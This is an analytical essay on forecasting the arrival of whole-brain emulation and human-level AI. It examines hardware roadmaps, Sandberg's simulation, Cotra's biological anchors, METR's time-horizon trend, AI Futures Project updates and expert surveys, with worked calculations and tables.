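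Schons thinks that someone could produce an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain this small in three to eight years, or between 2029 and 2034. He based the range on conversations with dozens of experts and on guesses from technological trends, and said the date depends on conditions that include some technical breakthroughs and an investment of around $100 million. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, published the same range for the zebrafish and the fruit fly without mentioning those conditions, and put human emulation "a few decades away". The institute's article isn't independent support for the range, because it was about the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Schons managed and one of the institute's scientists helped to write.

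The main obstacle to emulating larger brains is recording neural activity. By Schons's figures, researchers in the 1980s could sample about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Today they can sample a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. A whole mouse brain would need 14 billion a second and a human brain 17 trillion. If recording kept improving at the average rate of the past 40 years, it would be fast enough for a mouse brain in the early 2050s and a human brain in about 2080. These dates may be too optimistic, since light doesn't travel far through brain tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

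Yet Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s (or up to ten years later) and the first human one by the late 2040s. His dates come before the recordings would, because he is counting on not needing them. If researchers learn from small animals how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine what it does, they could work out the activity of a large brain from dead tissue, which they can study for as long as they like. Schons calls this approach speculative, and Zanichelli and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem. The late 2040s are at least conceivable if it works, but cheaper connectomes won't bring human emulation much closer if it doesn't.

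AI could help with that problem, but Schons doubts that it will shorten the whole schedule. The work has dozens of steps that must be done in order, and many involve handling tissue, where the pace depends on chemical processes that a faster computer can't speed up, such as the swelling of a polymer.

Dobromir Rahnev, a neuroscientist at Georgia Tech, is far more pessimistic. He wrote in 2025 that he would be shocked if mind uploading worked within the next 100 years, though he thought it might within 200. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* reproduces some of his reasons. He argues that even a complete map of the neurons and their connections would accomplish little, because every neuron constantly adjusts how it works and a model has to include those adjustments. Nobody knows whether modeling the brain down to its molecules would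 be enough. He also considers replacing a brain's neurons with artificial ones, one at a time, but scientists can't yet replace even one.

Schons wouldn't dispute much of that list. He and Rahnev differ mainly in how quickly they expect researchers to solve those problems, and neither gives a calculation that would settle the disagreement. Rahnev is also writing about moving a particular person into a computer, while Schons's date is for a generic emulation. Schons could therefore be right about an emulation around 2050, and Rahnev could still be right that nobody will be uploaded before 2125.

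## Models that compute a date

A disagreement like the one between Schons and Rahnev is easier to examine when forecasters write their assumptions as a calculation, because anyone can then change an assumption and see how much the predicted year changes. Sandberg and Bostrom did this for computing power in their 2008 roadmap, where they estimated the year in which a million dollars would buy a computer fast enough to emulate a human brain in real time.

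### The roadmap's hardware dates

The predicted date depends on how much detail the brain model needs. The coarsest model considered treats groups of neurons as single units. A spiking network tracks when each neuron fires. An electrophysiological model divides each neuron into about ten thousand compartments and tracks the electrical state of each one. Finer models add the chemicals inside the cell, then its proteins, and eventually individual molecules.

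For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of quantities to track by the calculations each needs per time step and the number of steps per second. A model that includes chemicals has about 10¹⁸ quantities, each needing 1,000 calculations 10,000 times a second, which makes 10²⁵ calculations per second. They then extended two trends in the price of computing power, which had been falling tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

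| What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Year a $1 million ordinary computer suffices | Year a $1 million supercomputer suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each compartment | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
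| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Three of these years have passed. The 2023 date for ordinary computers was about right, since a million dollars then bought roughly 30 of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, which together do about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second. The 2019 date for supercomputers was far too early. The first machine to pass 10¹⁸ calculations per second on the standard benchmark was Frontier, in 2022, and it cost about $600 million. Part of the error comes from the starting point of the supercomputer column, because its 2008 entry refers to Roadrunner, the record holder at the time, which cost about $100 million.

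On the slower, ordinary-computer trend, a project with a billion dollars could start 19 years earlier, in 2023 for a spiking network. Frontier also fits that date well, so this trend looks like the better guide. It gives 2049 for a billion-dollar computer that can run an electrophysiological model. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if that level of detail is enough. On this trend, their conclusion holds only narrowly, and only for a project with a billion dollars.

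Moderate errors in the computing requirement have little effect on the predicted date. The roadmap prints 10¹⁸ for a spiking network, but its inputs multiply to 10¹⁹. That factor of ten moves the date by only four to six years. Choosing the wrong level of detail matters much more. If a brain model needs to include chemicals as well as firing, the date is 25 years later on the supercomputer trend and 45 years later on the other trend.

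These are all "not before" dates, because an emulation needs more than a fast enough computer. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought computers were already powerful enough to emulate a honeybee's brain, but nobody has done it.

### Sandberg's 100,000 imaginary futures

In 2014 Sandberg added the missing parts. He used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer many times over picks a random value for each uncertain quantity and works out the result. The spread of results serves as a probability distribution. Each run of his model has seven steps.

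1. Pick a level of detail at random, centred on detailed electrophysiology because that was the consensus at the 2007 workshop. This fixes the computing power needed.
2. Pick a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a random sample from historical data on computing prices and fit an S-shaped curve to it, so that progress eventually levels off.
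4. Find the year in which the budget buys enough computing power. In some runs that year never comes.
5. Pick a year within the following three decades when serious, industrial-scale research on brain scanning begins.
6. Pick how long scanning takes from that start, with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, and how long it takes to learn to turn scans into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30.
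7. Take the latest of the three years for hardware, scanning and interpretation. That is when the emulation arrives.

Here is one run with invented draws. Suppose the emulation requires an electrophysiological model, the budget is $100 million, research starts in 2026, scanning takes 12 years and interpretation takes 35. For simplicity, suppose also that computing follows the roadmap's ordinary-computer trend instead of an S-shaped curve. On that trend, $1 million would buy enough computing in 2068. Each tenfold increase in budget brings the date forward by 6.4 years, so $100 million would be enough in 2055. Scanning is ready in 2038 and interpretation in 2061. The emulation needs all three, so it arrives in 2061. The table shows the effect of changing one draw at a time.

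| Change | Hardware | Scanning | Interpretation | Emulation arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2055 | 2038 | 2061 | 2061 |
| Scanning takes half as long | 2055 | 2032 | 2061 | 2061 |
| Research starts ten years earlier | 2055 | 2028 | 2051 | 2055 |
| Budget is $1 million | 2068 | 2038 | 2061 | 2068 |
| Model needs chemicals too | 2074 | 2038 | 2061 | 2074 |

Faster scanning doesn't change the predicted date here, because scanning wasn't the bottleneck. Starting ten years earlier makes that date only six years earlier, because hardware then becomes the bottleneck.

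Sandberg simulated 100,000 such futures. Among those in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, with a quarter of arrivals before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. In 20% of all runs, the computers never became good enough. With those runs included, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2070.

Sandberg also tried a different set of historical computing prices, which moved the median slightly earlier, to 2059. That median covers only the runs in which emulation arrived. In 51% of the runs it never did, so there is no median date across all of them. Typical computing power per dollar in 2100 was about a trillion times lower with the second dataset than with the first. The two medians barely reflect this difference because both leave out the runs that failed.

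Changing the shape of the curve had a much larger effect. When Sandberg used a pure exponential, which never levels off, the median moved half a century later, to 2115. A pure exponential has a single growth rate, so fitting it to the whole record averages the faster growth since 2000 with the slower growth of earlier decades. An S-shaped curve can rise steeply through the recent data and level off later, and in most runs it reaches the level needed for emulation before it flattens.

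The middle half of the dates ran from 2053 to 2080 with one curve and from 2101 to 2129 with the other. Each range assumes that its curve is right, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which curve to use. Someone who saw only the first range would think emulation unlikely to arrive as late as 2115, though Sandberg got that date from the same price data.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson had criticised an earlier version of the model, the one with the 2059 median, on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In that version, the cost of computing relative to the money any project could have falls to a floor by about 2040 and stays there forever, which he called "crazy implausible". He argued that computing prices might fall more slowly, but that it is hard to see why artificial hardware should always remain more expensive than brains, which evolution hasn't optimised very well. A budget that never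 grows also implies that economic growth stops.

Hanson's point affects whether emulation arrives more than when. If budgets grew by 3% a year, they would grow tenfold in about 78 years, so a project that had a tenth of the money it needed when prices stopped falling would succeed 78 years later instead of never. Sandberg conceded in the later version that a rich enough civilisation might pay, and he used the exponential curve to remove the price floor. Every run with that curve eventually succeeds. A reader who accepted Hanson's objection and switched to the exponential version would therefore, without having learned anything about brains, become more confident that emulation will arrive but expect it 50 years later.

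Sandberg advised readers to take his dates "with a great deal of salt" and described the inputs as "the author's own guesses".

Hardware arrived last in 56% of the runs behind the 2064 median, compared with 35% for interpretation and 8% for scanning. With the other price data, interpretation most often arrived last, in 51% of runs. Emulation researchers now tend to see measurements of living brains as the main constraint. This doesn't quite contradict Sandberg, because the constraint depends on how detailed the emulation must be. If a spiking network is enough, computers like Frontier are already about fast enough, but researchers lack the data to set the network's parameters. If emulation requires the electrical state of every compartment, it needs ten thousand times as much computing power, and hardware could again arrive last. Sandberg's model also has no separate step for recording activity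 in a living brain. It uses one random number to represent the whole problem of getting from a scan to a working model, so its least detailed part covers the difficulty that worries researchers most.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Models for human-level machine intelligence also compute the date when a trend meets a requirement. The most influential was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. She forecast "transformative AI", which she defined in the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. A machine could match humans at intellectual work for some time before it had that effect.

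Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains that her main approach assumes a neural network about ten times the size of a human brain. She then estimated how much practice the network would need. Practising a task a million times costs little if each attempt takes a second, but a great deal if each takes weeks. At 2020 prices, training a network that size on the hardest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. To get a date, Cotra projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast better methods would reduce the amount needed, and how much companies would spend, and then worked out when they could afford the training.

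She called the method "biological anchors" because she used brains and evolution to estimate the computation needed. One anchor was the total computation done by all the animal brains that ever lived, since human intelligence evolved through them. She weighed several anchors together and gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

The anchors drew most of the criticism, but Cotra's biggest error was underestimating how quickly training methods would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares her inputs with what happened. She was close on spending and hardware prices. But she expected better methods to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the research group Epoch AI later estimated a factor of three. Altogether, effective computing power (the amount available,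 adjusted for how efficiently people use it) grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

- At 3.6 times a year, reaching that takes about 22 years, which gives 2042.
- Correcting only the figure for better methods raises growth to 8.3 times a year and gives 2033.
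- Correcting everything gives 2032.

Cotra's own date was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. Still, one input accounts for nearly all of the difference. Tom Davidson published a more elaborate version of her model in 2023, and correcting the same inputs there moves its median from 2043 to 2030. This shows that Cotra's inputs were wrong. It can't confirm the rest of the model, because 2030 is also a forecast, even though it agrees with what many people in the field already believe.

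Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a single study of six image-recognition programs, in which the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She adjusted that rate downwards because she thought image recognition was unusually easy to improve. The adjustment was reasonable, but it turned out to be in the wrong direction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that she had also entered several of the most important quantities in the model as single numbers instead of ranges, so its forecast was more certain than she had reason to make it. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

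In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, reports that her median moved from 2050 to 2040. It moved partly because progress had been faster than she expected and partly because she lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, so some of the ten-year shift comes from forecasting a different event.

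Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the whole method was mistaken. In his view, the amount of computing power that intelligence needs depends on how much its builders know. A brain shows how much evolution needed, but engineers who understood minds better might need far less. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods wouldn't work until the 2050s, he argued, people would probably find better ones before then.

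So far nobody has replaced the approach Cotra was extrapolating, and progress has mostly come from the growth in computing power she described. But judging by present forecasts, Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than hers. Her least accurate estimate was of how fast new knowledge reduces the need for computing power, which is close to what he had said she couldn't know. His argument would have been hard to plan with, because it implied only that the date would be earlier than hers, not how much earlier.

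### METR's time horizon

Many forecasters have since switched from estimating computing power to measuring what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives them a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

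The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the measured growth rate depends on the starting date. METR's January 2026 update gives three doubling times. A tenfold rise takes about 3.32 doublings (2^3.32 ≈ 10). The last two columns below extend each trend from Opus 4.5 to tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

| Models released since | Doubling time | Tenfold rise | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
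|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 21 months | July 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 14 months | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 10 months | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The dates given by the three trends span 17 months for month-long tasks and about 30 months for year-long ones. The data don't show which trend is right. Someone who thinks AI development changed in 2024 will use the trend since then, while someone who thinks the recent burst is temporary will use the longer record. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* falls between these views. It forecasts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once a kind of training that companies have been scaling up quickly takes up a large share of their computing, but it still gives a median of three years to human-level AI. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025)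 used a doubling time of 170 days and calculated that AI systems would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. With a doubling time of 89 days, the same calculation gives about two years.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two calculations used mostly the same models. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

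*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which moves a predicted date by three and a half to eight months, less than choosing a different starting year does. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time too.

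A tenfold rise in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In METR's table, GPT-4 from 2023 had a horizon of under 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from early 2025 had one of an hour. Some of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from systems passing through this easier range, although horizons kept growing beyond it.

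Even people who follow the trend closely have had to revise their forecasts. The growth rate from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast AI's software skills early that year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The growth rate may also have changed again. METR used internal data at Anthropic to estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in developing AI. It called the estimate very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

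The most serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR needs tasks that it can score, and companies can also train AI systems most easily on work that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Progress may have been faster than his comparison suggests, because OpenAI's staff may have given the later systems harder tasks. His claim that horizons are much shorter in internal use is harder to dismiss.

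METR's results support part of this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. METR had included longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Human-level machine intelligence would also need the kind of judgement required to design useful tests, so a date for month-long software tasks is not yet a date for human-level machine intelligence.

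### Medians that move every few months

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use METR's trend to predict when companies will have an "Automated Coder". By their definition, this happens when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They also forecast when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

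In April 2026, three months after publishing their model, they moved their forecasts for both milestones about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the changes to METR's revised tasks, the addition of three new AI systems, and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

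That last change is a judgement about where the finish line is. Cutting the requirement to a third saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. So on a simple extrapolation, more than a third of his revision came from changing his mind about what the milestone requires. (Their full model lets the doubling time shrink, which would make the share smaller.)

By August they had decided that this requirement was a serious weakness of the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to get a date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1.

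Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Changing only the estimate of current uplift moves the date a good deal.

| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
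|---|---|---|
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | Roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR experiment | Spring 2030 |

These figures all describe the present, yet the dates computed from them differ by two and a half years.

The August medians were slightly earlier than April's. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date and became a little more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three while already believing in a date around 2028, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group acknowledged that this might have influenced its choices, though its members tried to make them before looking at the results. They also stated for the first time that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They hadn't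 agreed on this before, so the April and August medians aren't quite forecasts of the same thing.

Everyone in the group weighs the model's answer against their own judgment. Brendan Halstead, the third author, lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, to allow for factors the model leaves out. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, and Lifland adjusted that too, putting his own median at 2030. He now thinks his adjustment was an improvement.

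### Uses for a model whose date is doubtful

A model can be useful even if nobody trusts its date, because readers can check and correct its inputs long before they can test its output. A bare forecast of "around 2050" has no inputs to correct. Nobody can test Cotra's forecast of the 2050s for decades, but within two years readers of her report were asking why she had assumed such slow progress in training methods when newer data suggested a much faster rate. Correcting that one number in 2022 would have immediately shown how much earlier the date should be.

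Writing the inputs down also shows what two people disagree about. If one expects human emulation in the 2040s and another in the 2080s, the roadmap's table suggests that they may disagree about whether a brain model needs to include chemicals. Experiments on small animals could help answer that question. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted emulation proposals to list the main uncertainties and an experiment to reduce each one.

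Models are also better at ruling dates out than at picking one. Karnofsky describes biological anchors as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. If an emulation has to model proteins, then on the roadmap's slower trend even a billion-dollar computer won't be fast enough until about 2074, and anyone who promises an earlier date has to explain how they will avoid that requirement. These limits also depend on the models' assumptions. Cotra's low probability for the next decade looked like such a limit, but it was the part of her forecast that held up worst.

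Some of a model's results hardly depend on the year. In Sandberg's simulation, if hardware arrives last, researchers will probably have emulated smaller animals first, and a million dollars will run at most one human emulation at first. If interpretation comes last, the breakthrough may follow decades of apparent failure, and computers may by then be cheap enough to run thousands of emulations for the same money. A government that wants time to prepare therefore has reason to watch which part of the work is furthest behind, whether it expects emulation in 2064 or in 2115.

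## Surveys and collections of expert predictions

Most people who predict a date for human-level machine intelligence name a year in a book, interview or survey without building a model to compute it. It is too early to check most of these dates, but they can be compared with each other. If experts know roughly when human-level machine intelligence will arrive, their dates should be fairly close together and shouldn't depend much on how the question is worded.

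### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala analysed the best-known collection in 2012. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about artificial intelligence made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival. These were phrased differently, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which someone gave a 50% chance. If someone predicted only a superhuman machine, or only a partly intelligent one, he used that date without correcting it. He also had to guess what people meant by phrases like "during this century". Armstrong notes in *AI timeline prediction data* that one of the 95 was his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, a date he no longer stood by.

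The dates varied so much that two predictions were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts were predicting badly, which seems right, since at most one of two dates fifty years apart can be close to the truth. They also found that the predictions clustered, with 34 of the 95 (36%) putting AI between 16 and 25 years in the future. That distance is convenient for a researcher because it is near enough to make her work seem relevant and far enough away that nobody is likely to check the date during her career. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, most of them made before the late 1980s, and these showed much the same pattern.

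The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who said in 1965 that AI was a hundred years away would not yet have been proved wrong by 2012, so the predictions that had failed by then were bound to be mostly of short waits. A prediction of "twenty years" can also be right even if forecasters habitually make it. Anyone who made it in 2010 was predicting 2030, which is close to the date many forecasters give now.

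Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation for such dates, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law. For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the person would live. Only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the person's expected death, before or after. If the dates had been spread evenly over fifty years, about a fifth would have fallen in any ten-year window within that period.

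AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, later checked the same idea in another way. If people expect AI within their own lifetimes, older people should predict shorter waits. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the collection, gives a correlation of practically zero (−0.017) between a person's age and the predicted wait.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala claimed that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. According to *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), this claim came from misreading a spreadsheet. The published data had no column showing who was an expert, but it had a column for how each person had arrived at the date, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority". That entry seems to have meant that the person relied on an expert's intuition, their own or someone else's, without giving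 further reasons.

The label appears on 62 predictions, the same number that the paper attributed to experts, and the remaining 33 match its count for non-experts. Several people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, were in both groups because they had relied on intuition on one occasion and given an argument on another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error. They had actually compared predictions with and without stated reasons, and had not separated even those cleanly.

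Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's occupation. The artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers in the table work specifically towards a machine that can do most kinds of intellectual work.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
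| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years, but this doesn't show that they knew more. People who think AGI is close are probably more likely to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise. The groups are also small. In the cleaned collection, the predictions made since 2000 include 13 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, and just 6 each by futurists and others, so changing one prediction in either of the last two groups would move a percentage by about 17 points.

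The corrected data no longer support the claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates. They still show wide disagreement, which doesn't depend on the misread column, and they still count against the lifetime idea. The evidence for a cluster is weaker. Armstrong thought that every group except the "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years, but only about one in four ordinary AI researchers chose that range. The correction doesn't affect the argument that predicting when AI will arrive is the kind of task experts do badly, since that argument didn't use these data.

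### People who volunteer a date

Everyone in the collection had chosen to make a prediction in public, and someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 2150. To see how much this matters, AI Impacts compared the public statements with answers from similar people in seven surveys and sets of interviews.

In three of the seven, the median date was later than in the matching statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In three others it fell within the range the statements suggested, and in one it was two years earlier. AI Impacts describes the difference as roughly a decade.

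That figure is very rough. The 23-year difference comes from comparing a survey with the "others", a group with few predictions. Sorting people into groups also took guesswork, and one set of interviews appears on both sides of the comparison, which makes the two kinds of answer look more alike than they are. Public statements could also hide part of the difference, because someone who says AI will exist by 2060 may think it likely by 2040 but have been asked only about 2060. Surveys more often ask directly for the year at which the chance reaches 50%. It is reasonable to believe that volunteered dates are too early as a sample of expert opinion, but there isn't good reason to believe that adding ten years corrects them.

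The oldest survey points in the same direction. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, their answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that by January 2015, 43 years after the poll, almost three quarters of these predictions had not yet been proved wrong.

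The public statements from that period are much more optimistic. The cleaned collection has only six from before 1980, and all six predicted a wait shorter than the whole collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. The reputation of 1960s and 1970s AI researchers for absurd optimism may fit the few who made headlines better than it fits their colleagues. Armstrong and Sotala's data had counted Michie's 67 respondents as a single prediction, so the collection couldn't show this difference.

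Michie claimed little for the poll, writing that an objective basis for such forecasts "is lacking at present" and that one could only record samples of opinion.

### Half a century later

Surveys of AI researchers became common only in this century. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025 edition) reports a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median date for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person was between 2040 and 2050.

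AI Impacts began the longest series of surveys in 2016. It questions researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption, so their answers are conditional forecasts. AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable.

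| Survey | Respondents | Median date for all tasks | Median date for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(The paper on the 2023 survey implies 2060 for all tasks in 2022, a year later than AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives.)

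Over eight years, the predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the shift in the predicted date came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the fourteen months between them, ChatGPT came out and the median date moved about 12 years earlier. AI Impacts also went from inviting authors at two venues to six, so the two surveys didn't sample quite the same population. Even so, if a year of news can move the median by more than a decade, the predicted date was never accurate to within a few years.

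AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest survey in December 2024, so the results were already old when they came out. If predictions have kept changing as fast as before, the same people might give a noticeably different date now. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey went to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it recruits participants.

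People who expect little progress in AI may be less willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this kind of selection among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that uneven response rates across, say, countries or career stages skewed the results, but it can't show whether the optimists in each group were more likely to reply.

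The medians also depend on how analysts combine the answers. A typical respondent gives three pairs of numbers, for example a 10% chance in 10 years, 50% in 30 and 90% in 80. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must use judgement both to fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and to merge the curves into one. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of automating all jobs within about 120 years, while the median individual answer was 100 years.

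Respondents' backgrounds mattered even more. In the same survey, researchers from Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. The two groups publish in the same places and read the same papers, so the gap probably doesn't come from one group knowing something about the technology that the other didn't.

### All tasks and all occupations

The gap between the two columns of dates is the strongest evidence that such answers aren't stable beliefs. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Researchers who give machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2042 should therefore give them at least a 50% chance of doing every occupation by then, yet the survey's date for all occupations is 2098.

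AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But because people were assigned to the questions at random, the two groups should have held much the same views on average, and the difference must come from the questions.

The researchers who ran the 2023 survey say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that they don't know what causes the gap. They agree that the wording must have changed the answers if both questions describe the same event, but they think it debatable how tasks relate to occupations. They also point out that only the question about tasks tells people to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, and that the question about occupations comes after several others about particular jobs. For the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports much the same reply, that the cause is unclear and that definitions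 and wording may both contribute.

The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap. In the 2023 survey, the chance that machines could do every task was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which suggests roughly 30% by 2037. The chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2037 was only 10%. For the assumption to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to believe there was about a two-thirds chance that something would derail science within fourteen years, and few of them can have thought that.

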